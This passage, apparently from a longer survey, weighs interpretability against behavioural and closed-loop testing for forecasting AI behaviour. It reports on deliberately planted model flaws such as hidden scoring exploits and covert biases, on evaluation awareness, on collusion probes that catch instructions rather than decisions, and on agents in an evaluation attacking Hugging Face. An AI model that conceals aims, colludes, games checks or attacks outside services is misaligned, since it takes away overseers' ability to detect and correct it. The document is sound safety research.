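Much of the discussion of *The limited upside of interpretability* is about how much one needs to know. One commenter gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who understands roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find that an AI system contains a computation that checks whether it is still being tested. If they changed the result of that computation and the system began trying to scam people, they would have learned something important without predicting its every action. The commenter calls this story unrealistically optimistic, but it is compatible with the argument from irreducibility.

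The chess example works partly because the environment is simple. The rules never change, and AlphaZero's moves don't alter the game it will play next. We can be less sure that a sales agent will make money, because its customers and competitors will adapt to it.

Another commenter objects that the argument "proves much too much", since people are at least as complicated as AI systems, yet we predict them fairly well from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agrees, but replies that the difficulty is finding someone's intentions by examining their brain. Biologists learned by watching behaviour that evolution has given animals a drive to have sex, which no longer reliably leads to offspring once birth control exists. They still can't read that drive from the genes. Park expects deceptive intentions in a neural network to be similarly hard to read, and doubts that a sign of deception found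 in testing would be guaranteed to work in a new environment.

Another commenter responds to the word "guaranteed" by noting that no science apart from fundamental physics can guarantee its predictions in new conditions, yet many of them are useful. Chemistry's predictions do well in new conditions and ecology's do badly, and it is hard to know in advance which field the study of neural networks will resemble. The commenter also thinks irreducibility is an unhelpful concept because it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. These points are sound, and they leave Park with the narrower claim that inspection will improve too slowly for anyone to rely on it.

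Running the system instead of inspecting its parts is also difficult, because a developer can't safely find out whether a model would betray its users by giving it a real chance to do so. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues against relying on interpretability, but it also notes that tests of inputs and outputs have clear problems, since models can already detect when they are being evaluated. Any objection to inspection based on uncertainty about new environments also applies to these tests.

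In the same discussion, Ellen replies that deception and the intention to kill are the easiest dangers to detect, because some part of the system represents them. Many of the loops in earlier sections involve no such intention. The market forecaster has no goal of making attendance swing, and two shops that raise their prices after every sale have no plan to collude. Looking for bad intentions would find nothing in either case, though it could help with a system that deliberately manipulates its users or with agents willing to join an attack.

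### What partial knowledge can guarantee

Engineers often show that a loop is stable without predicting its path. Suppose separate inspections show that a system's output never changes by more than 0.5 units for each unit of change in its input, and that the environment never returns more than 1.6 units for each unit of change in that output. One trip round the loop then multiplies any deviation by at most 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so the deviation falls below 1% of its original size within 21 trips. If each trip adds a new disturbance of up to 1 unit, a deviation that starts at zero never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units. The general version of this result, the small-gain theorem, requires no further details about either part.

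The test is stricter than necessary. The rule that moves halfway to the latest count settles at b = −1.5, even though its largest lasting response is 1 and so the product is 1.5. For a large neural network, a limit that holds for every possible input may also be too loose to be useful. The guarantee also depends on getting the two numbers right, as the adaptive controllers showed when their designers left the fast parts of the machine out of their models.

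Inspecting a system's internals can't by itself predict what a closed loop will do, because the outcome also depends on how the environment responds. Neither Park nor Ellen shows that inspection is useless, or that a forecast based on both the internals and the environment must fail. In the example above, inspection gives the 0.5, but the 1.6 has to be measured in the environment. If people come to trust the system more and their response rises to 2.2, the product becomes 1.1 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though nothing inside the system has changed.

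## What inspection and testing have predicted so far

A guarantee like the small-gain theorem's requires one number from inside the system and another from its environment. Most inspection experiments have aimed only to determine what a single model does now, or what it will do after one more round of training. Some methods that ignore the model's internals have predicted more about the feedback loop.

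### Searching for a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it. Because the first team knows the flaw, the game shows whether a method of inspection works. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit faults in its own scoring and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim.

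People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game many times. They could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internal activity. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The tools for reading internal activity and searching training data were both key to winning. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game.

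*AuditBench* is a much broader test, with 56 models made by planting 14 behaviours in four ways. One model flatters its users, for example, and another secretly favours Russia's interests. An investigating agent examined each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
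| none | 35.5% |
| changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| a helper model that writes many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| a helper model that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| a helper model that gives the model many plain texts to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools need no access to the internals. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One of the easier models to audit was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 with a tool that splits internal activity into labelled features, and in 15 with some of the tools that use a helper model.

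Anthropic's agents seem to have gained more from interpretability than those in *AuditBench*, perhaps partly because of how the behaviour was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. They add that narrow training of either kind may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. Behaviour that builds up over many rounds of user feedback develops gradually, so success with planted flaws may overstate how well inspection would find it.

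These games also don't test forecasting, because the behaviour is already in the model when the search begins and finding it doesn't require predicting how an environment will respond.

### Predicting the effect of further training

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that researchers can use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, to predict and control how narrow extra training shifts a model's character. These vectors are calculated from activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. Researchers record the activations when they prompt the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and again when they prompt it to suppress the trait. The persona vector for that trait is the difference between the two sets of activations.

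Before training, a developer could therefore pass new training text through the current model and measure how far the activations lie along each vector. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tried this on two kinds of text that taught a model the same seven false facts. Of eight traits, only sycophancy distinguished the two kinds on every fact, and that difference was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. The method also detects only traits that someone has chosen in advance. If sycophancy had not been among them, it would have missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

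*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that a persona vector taken early in a model's first stage of training could still steer the finished model when researchers added it to the activations. This shows that the vector still corresponds to the same trait after much more training. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted, at that early point, how strongly the finished model would display the trait.

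Behaviour alone can predict a good deal about the effects of training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on bad advice in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They used many training settings and found a simple relationship. If p is the rate of unsafe answers in the trained subject and r is the rate in another subject, then approximately

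z(r) = c + m·z(p),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes 1). For each pair of subjects, much the same c and m fitted most of the models. As an invented example, with c = −0.3 and m = 0.8, a rate of 50% in medicine would mean 38% in repairs, and 84% would mean 69%.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it on the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. A developer who knows the line can test a model on one subject and estimate its results on the others without examining its internals. Changing only the last few layers during training also reduced the spread of unsafe advice, so knowing where training acts still helped control it.

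This forecast extends from one subject to another in a model that has finished training, while a persona vector can forecast changes across one round of training. Neither method predicts how people will respond to the new model, so neither can forecast a feedback loop over many rounds.

### Predicting how a changed input changes the output

An environment acts on a deployed model mainly by changing its inputs. To predict a feedback loop, an inspector would at least need to know how the model responds to changed inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether reading activations helps predict that response.

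Researchers collected odd behaviours that models showed on ordinary prompts, edited the prompts and measured the effect. In one case, the model Gemma was given a function named randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers it returns in 26 of 30 answers. After max and min were renamed a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Another model then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less.

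The predicting model always had the original conversation. In some trials it could also use one of three tools for reading activations, all of which had been useful in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for predicting models from three companies. The tools often picked out both the edited detail and the behaviour. But one tool, which describes activations in words, explicitly identified the detail as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it was the cause.

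Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations and excluded those that alter them, because altering a model's internals comes close to running the experiment. Running the experiment is also cheap, at about $1 to $2 for a full investigation with 5 to 15 edits. For a harmless question about a single model, inspection therefore needs to offer some advantage over simply trying the edit. It would be more useful where a trial is dangerous, or where the changed inputs would come from people whom nobody can simulate well.

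An older experiment raised similar doubts about methods that record the activity of parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip, the MOS 6502, while it ran three video games. They could record every transistor and remove any one of them. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the other two, because each transistor does a small, general job that one game may need and another may not. The result could be misread as showing that those transistors were specific to that game. The analyses found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

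Perfect access to the chip's parts did not produce understanding, a result that critics of mechanistic interpretability can cite. But engineers do understand the chip because they know its design, so the experiment shows a weakness in particular methods, not a limit on all inspection. The auditing agents did gain from reading internals, which defenders can cite in turn. On the evidence so far, reading internals can suggest what to test but rarely replaces the test.

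### Reading the internals of a group

Inspecting one agent at a time can miss what a group does together. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, on committees of language-model agents, some of which had secret instructions to collude. The researchers combined the agents' scores into one score for the group.

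They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random colluding case than to a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. When they moved the probes to blackjack games in which colluding players signalled through their public behaviour, the best method for each of four models scored 0.99 to 1.00. The probes worked only partly in environments where agents had begun to collude without instructions. In one of these, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor that read messages would have missed nearly all of the collusion.

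In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) suspected that probes for collusion detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. They added agents that received the same instruction and a note saying the agent had decided to refuse. The published type of probe scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, no better than chance. A second published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. A new probe, trained with refusers as counterexamples, separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 without the instruction in the context.

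They also found that a detector's score can depend on when it is applied. Each committee discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. A rule that checked only who had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A detector tested only on finished episodes can therefore appear to predict an outcome that its input already contains.

Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still had some predictive power, scoring 0.73 without the instruction in the context. When set to flag 1% of honest discussions, it caught 45% of attempts to collude. If one discussion in a thousand involved collusion, 100,000 discussions would produce 45 correct alarms and about 999 false ones. The warning came at most a few messages before the vote, which might be enough time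 to stop the vote, but the warning doesn't predict what the group will do next month.

### What observed behaviour leaves undecided

A tester can also ignore the internals and infer a system's beliefs from its choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out the limits of this inference in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They generously assume that the system's beliefs about the results of its actions are accurate in the environment where people have observed it, that it always picks the action it expects to work best, and that the tester knows its goal.

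Their main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. In the observed population, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients, and B works for all. The system must then treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

| Treatment | Success among patients with naturally healthy blood pressure, as a share of everyone | Possible success if everyone has healthy blood pressure |
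|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges are wide because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with healthy blood pressure. The system could predict that all of them would recover or that none would, so its estimate for B could be anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better. Two systems that behaved identically in every past case could therefore reasonably choose different treatments now.

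The observations do determine the choice if the new condition was already common enough. Suppose that 80% of patients had naturally healthy blood pressure, and that A again worked for half of them and B for all of them. Then A could succeed in 40% to 60% of all patients and B in 80% to 100%, so the system will choose B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that these ranges are as narrow as the data allow. Observing the system in more environments can narrow them. But if the system learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. If its beliefs are only roughly accurate, the ranges widen. With errors of up to 10 percentage points by the paper's measure, B could be 55 points worse than A instead of 40.

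The theorems concern one decision after one change, and their models contain no loops. In a closed loop, the system's own decisions keep producing new conditions, so a tester has to ask the same question again each round. The two possible medical systems have different internal estimates about the untested patients. Reading internals could in principle show which system is present, although the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried did not help with a similar question.

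### Recorded roads and simulated roads

Self-driving researchers have compared testing a component alone with testing it in a feedback loop for longer than researchers in most fields. An open-loop test shows a driving program recorded scenes and compares its steering with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the program drives in a simulator, where its steering determines what it encounters next.

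Suppose two programs both steer 2 cm away from the human's path at every step. One always errs to the left, and the other alternates between left and right. Their average errors on recorded data are equal. After 100 steps without correction, the first is 2 metres off course, while the second has never been more than 2 cm off.

Codevilla and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with the same error on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove in simulation. Better choices of recorded data and error measure made the error agree more closely with driving performance. Dauner and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that planners that predicted the human driver's path well often drove poorly in closed loop, where a planner based on simple rules beat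 the learned ones.

Newer tests try to get some of the benefit of closed-loop testing with less computation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses recorded scenes to generate views of the same road from positions the car might have reached by mistake. Its scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop test. This works because the designers can guess which mistakes a car might make and generate the resulting views. It would be harder to predict what a user would say after a chatbot had changed their beliefs.

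A closed-loop score can also hide differences between controllers. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) cite controllers that only switch a motor fully on or fully off, which match ordinary controllers on standard simulated tasks but could damage a real machine. They also cite walking robots whose learned controllers perform much worse when the sensors become noisy, while a much simpler rhythmic controller with a competitive score keeps working. Cherep and colleagues conclude that testers should disturb the environment and observe the system's actions, as biologists do with animals, as well as record whether it succeeds.

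### Measuring feedback strength from two retrainings

For a model that developers retrain, the strength of the loop can sometimes be calculated directly. Hardt shows how to do this for the video platform described earlier, whose retraining rule, with feedback strength β and penalty δ, was

f(t+1) = (αf\* + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

The same equation holds one round later, with f(t+2) on the left and f(t+1) on the right. Subtracting one from the other removes the stable signal αf\*, which is the same in both, and leaves

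f(t+2) − f(t+1) = (β/(1 + δ))·(f(t+1) − f(t)).

If b is the second change divided by the first, then β = (1 + δ)·b. As with the market forecasts, this takes only three successive models, and the platform doesn't need to know how good the videos are or why people respond as they do.

Suppose that δ = 1 and that the predicted watch time for a video goes from 10 minutes to 9 and then to 8.25. The changes are −1 and −0.75, so b = 0.75 and β = 1.5. The part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the prediction is (1 + δ)·(9 − 0.75·10) = 3 minutes. The platform can now forecast every later model. The next prediction will be 7.69 minutes, and the series will settle at 3/(2 − 1.5) = 6 minutes.

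It can also forecast the effects of an untried policy, and it forecasts further ahead than the other methods in this section. Since β is above 1, removing the penalty would make the loop run away, although the sequence 10, 9, 8.25 shows no sign of this.

Hardt suggests that a platform could stop after two retrainings and switch directly to the performatively stable model for the unpenalized loss. In this example, that model predicts 3/(1 − 1.5) = −6 minutes, so the shortcut is useful only when β is below 1.

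With many videos, Hardt's formula pools the changes into a single b, which can mislead if videos differ. Suppose two predictions both fall by 1 minute in the first round, then one falls by 0.25 minutes and the other by 0.75 in the second. Their separate feedback strengths are 0.5 and 1.5, but the pooled estimate is 1. Calculating β separately for each video avoids this but gives noisier estimates. If sampling error shifts each fitted prediction by about 0.1 minutes, the estimate for a single video with a first change of 1 minute is typically off by about 0.3.

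A drifting environment causes a more serious error, because αf\* no longer cancels. If the video becomes more popular for outside reasons between the two retrainings, and the 3 minutes rise to 4.5, the second retraining gives (4.5 + 1.5·9)/2 = 9, the same as the first. The second change is zero, so the formula gives β = 0, and the platform would conclude that it has no influence.

A change in the feedback can be just as misleading. If the 3 minutes stay constant but β rises from 1.5 to 1.6, the predictions are 10, 9 and 8.7. The formula then gives 0.6, so the feedback appears much weaker even though it has become stronger.

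In the first of these cases, the error in β equals the outside change divided by the first change in the prediction (here 1.5/−1 = −1.5). The estimate is therefore least reliable when the loop has nearly settled, which makes a quiet period the worst time to measure the feedback. If the prediction moves only from 6.1 to 6.075, an outside change of 0.01 minutes shifts the estimate by 0.4.

Hardt notes that one can no longer estimate β from successive changes without knowing something about how the environment is drifting. The platform could instead run an experiment, raising its predictions by one minute for a random half of its videos and comparing the two halves' watch time on the same day. Any outside trend would affect both halves, so the difference would be an estimate of the average β. The estimate would be imperfect, because videos compete for viewers and promoting one half takes some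 viewers from the other.

### Testing the assembled system

Hardt's method needs a loop with one model and a simple response. When several agents, tools and people interact, the most direct approach is to assemble the system and run it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that they rely on eight assumptions, for example that a system will behave the same after the test as during it, and that results for the parts carry over to the whole. Agents that keep memories, choose their own tools and delegate work weaken all eight, so a system can pass every required test without giving good reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

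Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims. They could test a system for a limited set of missions, judge its whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Software could enforce some limits while the system operates. Test results would also have expiry conditions, since an agent that has gathered a month of memories differs somewhat from the system that passed the test. Some of the testing would therefore take place during deployment, with the system introduced gradually and measured repeatedly.

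Researchers testing a whole system can also disturb it deliberately. Calvano and colleagues provided a good model for such a test when they forced a price cut and saw how pricing programs punish undercutting. They did not need to know what the programs' internal estimates meant.

Testing costs rise quickly if failures are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand goes wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A run of *Vending-Bench*, the simulated vending business, used about 25 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, one run costs $125 and 3,000 cost $375,000. That would test one model in one simulated market. If ten agents might meet in any combination, there are 1,013 possible groups of two or more.

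More money would not speed up a loop that runs through monthly retraining, or make simulated people respond as real ones do. Some systems have no owner who could assemble them. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that share rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. The first kind can be assembled in a laboratory, and so can the second if its owners cooperate, but nobody has a list of the participants in the third.

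A realistic test can also cause real damage, as it did when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Cutting agents off from all outside services makes such a test safer, but it also removes the outside responses that a closed-loop test is meant to include.
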